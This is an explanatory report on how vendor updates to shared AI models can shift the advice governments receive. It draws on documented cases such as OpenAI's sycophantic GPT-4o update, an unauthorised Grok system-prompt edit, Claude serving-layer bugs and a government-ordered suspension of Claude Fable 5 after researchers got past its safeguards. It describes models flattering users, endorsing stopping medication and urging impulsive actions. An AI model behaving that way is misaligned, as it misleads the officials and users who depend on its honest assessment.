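# How AI vendor updates change the advice of many governments at once

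## Who takes advice from shared AI models, and what a vendor can change in them

Officials in many countries ask the same few commercial AI models about their work. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. They include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Most customers don't have their own copy of the model. They send questions to the vendor's computers and get answers back, so the vendor can change the model for everyone in a day or two, often without asking. An *update* is any change by the vendor that alters the answers of a model already in use, whether to the model itself, its instructions, its settings or its availability.

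Suppose a coastguard seizes two similar tankers in a strait on the same morning, one from each of two allied countries, and demands $40 million for the release of each. On Monday evening, the first cabinet's staff ask an AI model whether to pay or to refuse and send a naval escort, and it recommends paying. The vendor updates the model on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the second cabinet's staff ask the same question with the same facts, and the model recommends refusing. The first government pays and the second sends warships. When the two prime ministers speak, neither knows about the update, so each assumes the other's decision reflects a considered judgment about the coastguard. If both cabinets had asked on Wednesday, they would have agreed, and their agreement would have looked like two separate assessments.

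The tanker example is hypothetical. How close real governments are to that position depends on who consults the models and what they do with the answers, and there is little public evidence on either.

### Documented use by leaders and ministers

Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, told the business newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, for a "second opinion". He wanted to know what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he entered no security-sensitive information. Kristersson named no decision that the chatbots' advice had changed. But a chatbot consulted for opposing views loses its use if an update makes it more agreeable, and the person asking has no obvious way to notice.

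In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) writes that when an answer does not come easily in her academic work, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. An update to one model does not change the others, so a new disagreement between them may be a sign that one has changed.

Germany's digital minister and his ministry have given contradictory accounts of his chatbot use. The minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He enters loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group based in Germany and Switzerland, compares that interview with the ministry's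 reply to a freedom of information request for his prompts. The ministry said Wildberger had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister at all. Both statements can be true only if thinking about his work as minister doesn't count as part of that work, which AlgorithmWatch reasonably finds hard to accept.

Wildberger seeks advice from Claude daily, but no particular decision has been traced to it, and it may be that nobody could trace one. After five rounds of advice, the minister himself would struggle to say which ideas began with Claude. If the ministry does not count the use as official, nobody there is responsible for knowing which version of the model he used on a given day.

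Two other disclosures show politicians using AI, but neither shows that it changed a decision. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension reform his government had already decided on, and found the results astonishing, down to specific wording. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven of the questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT as technology secretary. One asked why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI, and another asked which podcasts he should appear on. The government then refused broader requests of the same kind, calling them "vexatious".

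Donald Trump's questions to Grok are the closest parallel to the tankers. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME article that drew on an interview with the president, reports that Musk came to the Oval Office in December 2025 and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reprints the passage. Trump was ordering missile strikes at the time on Venezuelan boats that he accused of carrying drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official in the room, Grok's answer described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and predicted that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets.

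Trump consulted Grok about an act of war, the operation to capture Maduro, weeks before he ordered it, but it is unclear whether the advice changed anything. He asked for a forecast of public feeling rather than whether to go ahead, and the strikes on the boats had already begun. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reported no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (2026), added that the public has no record of the exchange and that TIME's account relies on the official who was present. Without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell how Trump worded the question, which version of Grok answered it, or whether the previous or next version would have given a less favorable forecast.

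According to TIME, officials said that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". That kind of trust attaches to the product's name. The vendor can put a different model behind the same name a month later, and the new model inherits the old one's reputation whether or not its advice is as good.

The best example of a chatbot's output setting a military in motion is an error by someone far more junior than a leader. House Judiciary Democrats (2026), the letter demanding that the White House keep its chatbot records, cited press reports about a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. An intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to intercept it when officials found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The letter comes from Trump's political opponents, relies on the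 press for this account, and does not link the mistake to an update. The case does show that a chatbot's answer can affect a military operation without any leader having used the chatbot.

AlgorithmWatch gives a further example, which it calls "extreme, and admittedly unprovable". When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked backwards from the numbers to a simple formula. They then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" a trade deficit, along with warnings that it was crude. If officials did take the tariffs from a chatbot, its advice decided policy. The episode also shows that Bryson's habit is of limited help to a government, since models from different vendors can give the same bad answer.

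### GenAI.mil

By far the largest group of official users on record works well below cabinet level. In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its civilian staff, contractors and military personnel (War Department, 2025). At first the platform offered only Google's Gemini for Government. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the department was adding government versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and that the platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million.

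All three models may handle sensitive information as long as it is unclassified. Staff probably use them mostly for routine work. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. GenAI.mil is therefore evidence that staff use AI for drafting and advice on a very large scale, but not that it has changed any particular decision. But officials pass routine papers up to their superiors, so a minister who has never used a chatbot may still read its advice in a briefing note. AlgorithmWatch, drawing on the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that chatbot answers can pass from junior officials to senior ones and on to ministers without anyone examining the trade-offs in them.

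### What a vendor can change

Several components stand between an official's question and the answer on the screen, and the vendor can change most of them separately.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them. The model uses them to turn a question into an answer, one word or piece of a word at a time. The vendor first trains the model on a large amount of text, then adjusts the weights in *post-training* to shape how the model behaves towards users, including how warm, blunt or definite its answers are. A model with new weights is a new model, even if the vendor keeps the old name. If the vendor keeps the weights private, only the vendor can change them. Some vendors publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can retrain their own copy without affecting other people's.

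The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's question. In a consumer app, the vendor writes it. When a ministry builds its own tool on a vendor's model, the ministry writes one, and the vendor may add another that the ministry never sees. An employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Adding one instruction to be decisive could change the model's advice in the tanker case from "pay" to "refuse".

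The *serving layer* is the software and settings that run the model's weights. It can route an easy question to a small, cheap model and a hard one to a large model, and it limits how much reasoning the model does before answering. This choice is partly visible on GenAI.mil, where Grok's users can pick "fast" or "expert", or pick "auto" to let the software decide. The serving layer may also fetch documents or web pages for the model to use. Gemini for Government uses results from Google Search, so its answer about the strait could differ on Wednesday, without any update, because the search returned different pages. Vendors control most of the serving layer but leave a few settings to the customer.

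Safety filters are also part of the serving layer, and they can remove advice altogether. A filter is a rule or a small second model that inspects the question or the draft answer and blocks it or replaces it with a refusal. A filter might stop questions about blockades, weapons or casualties, which are the questions governments ask in a crisis. The vendor sets the filters and may let large customers loosen them; a government can also add its own. Tech Times UK's *Trump's New AI Chatbot Challenges His Viral Claims* (2026) reported that a new chatbot on America.gov, a US government website, at first answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election but soon afterwards was refusing political questions. Either a new filter or a new line in the system prompt could have caused the change, and a member of the public would see the same refusal in both cases.

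The last thing a vendor can change is *availability*. It can retire a model, restrict it to certain customers or cut a customer off, and officials who lose one model will ask another and get that one's advice. Governments can also cut off their own officials' access. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Claude was missing from GenAI.mil, although Anthropic had won a defence contract alongside the other three companies. In February 2026, after a dispute over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology by the end of September at the latest. This was a president's order rather than a vendor's update, but it changed the advice an analyst who had been using Claude would get, just as new weights from Anthropic would have.

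### Four ways of access, and how an update reaches each

The simplest way to use a shared model is through a *consumer app*, a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone or web page. Paid office versions work in much the same way. Britain's justice ministry, for example, arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants. To update the model, the vendor switches its own servers to the new version, which may answer the next question anyone asks. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached users this way, and the company withdrew it within days because it flattered them. A vendor may also spread the change over some hours or days, during which two advisers in the same office can be using different versions without knowing it.

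A government that wants its own tool usually connects to a vendor's model through a *programming interface*, a channel through which one program sends questions to another. Redbox, a British government tool with more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, worked partly this way, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such arrangements can change quickly. By October the government was winding Redbox down, as departments moved to Microsoft's Copilot and the Cabinet Office to Gemini.

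Whoever builds such a tool has to name the model it calls, using either an alias or a snapshot. An *alias* is a name that the vendor can point at a newer version without the customer changing anything. A *snapshot* is a dated version that the vendor says it will not alter. For example, OpenAI has offered the alias "gpt-4o" and the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" for the same product. A tool that calls the alias gets new weights on the day the vendor points it at a newer version, while a tool that calls the snapshot keeps the old weights until the vendor retires them.

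In a *government cloud*, such as GenAI.mil, the model runs separately from the public service, in data centres that the government has approved for its own information. The department or its contractor can decide when to admit a new version, if the contract allows it. The Pentagon's policy is to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which favours admitting them quickly. Until a new version is admitted, the government copy is older than the public one. A general using ChatGPT on a private phone and a staff officer using ChatGPT on GenAI.mil may then be consulting different models under the same name.

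Finally, a government can run published weights on its own machines. Switzerland's GovGPT uses Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, and such a tool can run without a vendor's servers. The weights stay the same until the government's own staff replace them. The staff also take over the vendor's other work, including the filters and the system prompt, and they can change the advice by accident as easily as a vendor can.

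| Way of access | Who can change the weights | Who can change the system prompt | Who can change the serving layer and filters | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Vendor, at any time | Vendor; users may add their own instructions | Vendor | Vendor |
| Programming interface | Vendor, at any time behind an alias; behind a snapshot, only by retiring it | The government's developers; the vendor may add to it | Mostly vendor | Vendor |
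| Government cloud | Vendor supplies new weights; the department may control when they arrive | Department and vendor, depending on the contract | Vendor, cloud host and department | Vendor, cloud host or department |
| Own machines | The government's staff | The government's staff | The government's staff | The government's staff |

Most of the documented leaders seem to be in the first row. Kristersson and Wildberger both named ordinary commercial products, and Trump tried Grok with its owner present. So the people whose decisions matter most may have the least control over when the model they consult changes.

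### Tone, risk appetite and sycophancy

An update can make advice more or less accurate, and officials know to check facts. Other changes leave every fact in place. Take the answer that the first cabinet received on Monday:

> I recommend paying the $40 million release fee, which will almost certainly bring the ship home within a week. Refusing and sending an escort carries an even chance of losing nothing or losing $80 million.

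*Tone* is how urgent, warm, formal or confident an answer sounds. A change in tone alone does not alter the recommendation or the odds given.

> Pay the release fee, and pay it tonight. Every hour in that harbour deepens a humiliation that the whole region is watching. It costs $40 million and the ship will almost certainly be home within a week. Refusing is a coin toss with $80 million at stake.

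The tone of advice matters because a frightened cabinet decides differently from a calm one. People in politics seem to agree. Lloyd (2026), in *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*, reported that an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had been photographed asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive". A vendor's update can make a model's output more emotive without the user asking for it.

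*Risk appetite* is how readily a model recommends a gamble over a safer option of similar expected value. Expected value is the average result over many repetitions. The escort has an even chance of costing nothing or $80 million, so its expected cost is $40 million, the same as the fee. Since the two options are equal on this measure, the recommendation depends on the model's risk appetite.

> Refuse the fee and send an escort. Sending an escort carries an even chance of losing nothing or losing $80 million, and the chance of losing nothing is worth taking. Paying the fee costs $40 million and will almost certainly bring the ship home within a week.

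This is the second cabinet's answer from Wednesday. Both it and Monday's answer would pass a fact-check, and neither is wrong by itself, because reasonable people differ over such gambles. Only someone who compared the two would see that the advice had become bolder.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It needs something to agree with. Say the minister has mentioned, while asking, that she is inclined to refuse:

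> You are right to refuse, and few leaders would have seen it so clearly. An escort has an excellent chance of bringing the ship home at no cost, while paying would throw away $40 million.

The model now rates the escort's chance of success as excellent rather than even. If told that the minister was inclined to pay, a sycophantic model would have called the escort reckless. Officials can detect this sycophancy by asking twice, changing only the apparent preference, and checking whether the assessment of the evidence changes with it. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests of this kind, using prompts that German officials might write. In one, the prompt named the politician who would receive the advice, either a Social Democrat or a Christian Democrat. Swapping the name reversed the answer on which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based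 answer. Similar swaps in other tests made no such difference, and sometimes the answer included a note that the prompt was asking for support for a particular view.

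## What happened in past updates, starting with GPT-4o in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT far more sycophantic, and the change reached users around the world within two days. OpenAI undid it the following week and published a detailed account of what went wrong. This is one of the best-documented cases of an update changing the kind of advice a model gives.

### The GPT-4o update

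GPT-4o was the model most ChatGPT users were using at the time. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and had since released several major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the company began rolling out the faulty update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a *rollback*, which took about 24 hours and returned users to the previous version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would "hopefully" be finished for paying users later that day,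 Fortune reported.

Within a week, ChatGPT ran on the old weights, then new weights, then the new weights with a different system prompt, and then old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first, shorter explanation, gives ChatGPT 500 million weekly users. Some of them will not have opened the app during those few days, so the number who received a sycophantic answer is smaller and unknown.

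In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Nothing in the entry gave users reason to expect more flattery.

The most famous example came from a user who proposed to sell excrement on a stick. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the reply, which called the idea "genius" and praised the user's planning. According to the user, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in it. More worryingly, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected reports of answers that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. These are extreme cases that users chose to share, so they do not show how far the model's ordinary advice moved. But OpenAI acknowledged that, besides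 flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A cabinet adviser that did the same would be dangerous even without the flattery.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI updates GPT-4o through further post-training. The relevant stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system scores them. The system then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

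The April update combined several changes, including better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

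A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a minister describes a weak plan, and the model drafts a frank answer and a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 6. OpenAI then considers two new signals that reflect what users enjoy, each of which gives the frank answer 5 points and the flattering one 9. If OpenAI adds either signal alone, at a fifth of the total score, the frank answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it adds both, each at a fifth, the primary signal counts for only three-fifths, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then pushes the model towards flattery.

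### Why review missed it

OpenAI checked new models in four ways before launch. Staff ran *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. Experienced employees talked to the new model and judged how it felt, which staff called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions such as those about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

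None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that pleased people by agreeing with them would do well on it. The new reward signal had already brought the same preference into training, so OpenAI was in effect using user approval both to train the model and to check the result.

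Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed a few people's unease against favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A government testing its own AI adviser could easily make the same choice, since an official's sense that the new version is too eager is hard to defend against good scores.

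### What OpenAI promised, and whether it kept its word

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when its metrics looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let users opt in to an early trial version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and let users choose among several default personalities.

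The promises about testing are the hardest to check, because the testing happens inside the company. Georgetown Law concluded in July 2025 that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had carried out its corrective actions, because OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This suggests that OpenAI's monitoring after launch can catch problems, but the fault was not sycophancy, and the episode doesn't show whether a sycophantic model would now fail testing before launch.

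The promises about communication are easier to judge because the release notes are public, and the notes did improve. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but OpenAI admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. By early 2026, it was announcing quite small changes in manner, such as a more conversational default personality in January and fewer teasing phrases in March. Users could also choose a base style and tone by then, as OpenAI had promised. It listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but none for the changes in tone in January, February and March 2026.

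One change in 2026 fell well short of what OpenAI had promised. On 10 January the company reduced how long its GPT-5.2 Thinking model reasoned at the Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced the reasoning time at the Extended setting, which a careful official would pick for a difficult question. OpenAI first mentioned these reductions in its release notes 25 days later, on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting's reasoning time.

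### Which users got the April update

Anyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT got the new version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a change log and a way to defer updates. Another replied that ChatGPT users cannot choose which revision of GPT-4o they use.

Developers who used the model through the programming interface were better protected, depending on which model name their software called. OpenAI described the faulty update as a change to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT", and it appears not to have affected the dated snapshots. Researchers testing models for sycophancy told VentureBeat that they had used a version of GPT-4o from late 2024 through the interface, which predated the faulty update.

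Even the plain alias "gpt-4o" seems to have been safe, but only because OpenAI had not pointed it to a newer snapshot. It still led to one from August 2024, according to a post in another forum thread, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*.

The risky alias was a different one, "chatgpt-4o-latest", which OpenAI's developer documentation describes as pointing to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT is using. OpenAI delivered its March 2025 update through this alias, and Willison warned at the time that building software on it was risky because it tended to change without notice. The April update probably reached it too, although OpenAI did not mention the developer interface in its announcement.

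The rollback may not have removed all of the sycophancy. According to Fortune, Altman had complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" made the personality too sycophantic. If he meant the March update as well as the April one, the version OpenAI restored was still somewhat sycophantic.

### An edited instruction: Grok

GPT-4o's flattery came from new weights, but Grok's trouble in May 2025 came from its system prompt. Somebody at xAI, as the vendor was then called, had edited the prompt without permission. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit affected the version of Grok that replies to people on the social network X, and directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

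For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. Anyone who asked Grok a question on X that day could have received such an answer. Because the replies were public, people noticed almost at once.

The edit was easy to spot because it affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, many of the people asking would have taken the slanted answers for Grok's normal view. Foreign ministries could make the same mistake, since they regularly ask for briefings on other countries' politics.

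xAI reversed the edit and said that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised further checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had blamed an unauthorised edit for an earlier incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. After the May incident it began publishing Grok's system prompts, which at least lets outsiders look for changes. The new checks did not end the trouble: in July 2025, xAI had to reverse further changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist answers.

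### A replaced model: the launch of GPT-5

Both of those changes were mistakes, and the vendors reversed them within days. In August 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed ChatGPT by launching GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users, in stages, with business and education customers to follow. GPT-5 automatically selected how to handle each question, and OpenAI presented it as a simpler replacement for its collection of older models.

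OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users complained about the sudden loss, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to the encyclopaedia article *GPT-4o*. People on the free plan did not get it back. This time OpenAI had announced the new model, so users did not have to detect the change themselves, but they had no chance to prepare or to compare the two models' answers before losing the old one.

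Later retirements came with more notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, with no change to the programming interface. People who relied on the model in the app had 15 days to find another. When OpenAI retired three GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. An adviser who returned to an old conversation about a negotiation would still have seen the earlier advice, but a different model would have written any new replies.

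### Faults and settings in the serving layer: Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers for weeks although nobody had changed its weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarised the company's explanation. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. A second corrupted the output of several models. The third, an error in the software that helps select the next word, affected the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

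The routing bug began on 5 August, when it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 4 September as the bug's end date and lists the consumer app, the programming interface and the company's coding tool among the affected products. Using a dated version name would not have protected a customer, because the bug was in the systems that ran the model and the model's weights were intact.

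Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. Their reports of inconsistent answers at first looked like normal variation, and the three overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic later thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* noted that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Some of the corrupted answers contained odd characters or broken code, which are easy to see, but a slightly less well-reasoned recommendation would have been much harder to recognise as a fault.

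The company had a similar problem the following spring with Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting too long for answers. It told them about the change in the product, but most did not switch back. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.
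- On 26 March, it tried to save time and money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

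Customers who used the models through the programming interface were unaffected, because all three changes were in the programming tools built around it. The evidence therefore concerns the quality of code rather than policy advice. But the changes were ordinary. A ministry that wanted shorter briefings could easily add the same 100-word limit to its own system prompt, and its first test results might look just as reassuring.

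### A withdrawal ordered by a government

The Claude faults made answers worse, but in June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from answering at all. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

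Anthropic had released both on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received an order under US export controls, the rules that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

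The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was minor because several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A government that depended on Fable 5 for advice would have lost it just as quickly whether or not the order was justified.

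Customers regained access at different times. On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other domestic and foreign partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

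The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently because Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user who returned to Fable 5 in July could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 to a question that Fable 5 would have answered in June.

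Anthropic referred to Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but far fewer could have come to depend on it in three days. Forrester, a market research firm, judged in *Total Recall* that the withdrawal probably did little damage to businesses because most had not yet built anything important on the new models. It also warned that a future order might arrive much later in a model's life, and that the law might forbid the vendor to give notice. The order in this case applied to all foreign nationals, so officials of allied countries lost access on the same terms as everyone else.

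### The cases compared

No public evidence shows that any of these updates changed a government's decision. Such evidence would be hard to find, for the same reasons that outsiders cannot judge how much Grok's version affected its answer to Trump. So many people used ChatGPT that some officials very probably consulted the sycophantic GPT-4o, and they may not have known that anything was wrong.

| Case | What changed | Whom it reached | How people noticed | How long it lasted |
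|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, through new post-training | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week | User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring | About five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt, through an unauthorised edit | People who put questions to Grok on X | Irrelevant political replies in public | A few hours |
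| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Default model, with older ones removed | All logged-in ChatGPT users, in stages | OpenAI announced the launch; users complained about the loss of GPT-4o | Until GPT-4o returned for paying users; permanent for free users |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Serving layer, through three bugs | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and some requests to other models | User reports | 5 August to 4 September for the routing bug |
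| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default reasoning, handling of earlier reasoning, and system prompt | Users of Claude Code and two related products | User reports | 34, 15 and 4 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Availability, through a US government order | All customers of both models | Anthropic announced it | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 |

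## How far advice moves from one version to the next

People noticed most of the past incidents because something went visibly wrong. Researchers have also compared versions deliberately, by putting the same questions to each. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way and found large changes on several tasks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also repeated questions to the same version and reported that its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Those models are long out of date, but the second measurement still matters because a difference between two versions means little unless it is larger than the variation in one version's answers to the same question.

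For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked chatbots day after day to assess the same presidential actions and possible reforms. They also asked the Claude models when their training data ended. On 6 of 29 days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date from usual, and its political assessments changed on exactly those days. It rated the reforms as less contested and smaller in effect, and its comments were about 16% longer, but its scores for the presidential actions changed little.

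The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name on those six days. It wasn't the successor, Sonnet 5.5, which gave yet another date when it appeared in late September. A minister who asked on one of the six days whether a reform would meet opposition would have received a more reassuring answer than the day before, and only asking the model about itself would have revealed the change.

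### Risk appetite

The most detailed measurements of risk appetite come from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The researchers gave fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, a choice between a gamble and a sure amount of tokens, a made-up currency. The gamble has a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected value is 10. The sure amount takes eleven values from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers put each offer to each model 50 times.

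A model chooses the gamble until the sure amount is high enough, then switches to the sure amount. The switching point is its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. If the gamble has an expected value of 10 tokens, a model with a certainty equivalent of 7 is cautious, because it gives up 3 tokens of expected value to avoid the risk.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10, but 9.49 still counts as risk-neutral because the offers go up by whole tokens. A model that gambles when offered 9 and accepts when offered 10 switches somewhere in between.

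Suppose a government has an even chance of winning $20 million in arbitration, and the other side offers to settle. If the token results carried over directly, GPT-4.1 would recommend accepting $8 million, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 would recommend refusing it. All three would recommend refusing $5 million and accepting $12 million. Even a change in risk appetite this large affects the advice only on close decisions, but governments are most likely to want advice on those.

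Two features of the experiment limit how literally to take that example. First, Mikaelson and colleagues ran the OpenAI models without their built-in reasoning, which an official would probably leave on. Asking the older models to explain their thinking brought them closer to risk neutrality, so the gap between versions may be smaller in normal use. Second, the models' caution depended on the size of the sums. In a separate test with dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept a guaranteed payment about 8% below the expected value. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24% over the same range. A ministry that tests its adviser on small sums would therefore underestimate how cautious the model is about the sums cabinets deal with, which are often larger than $10 million.

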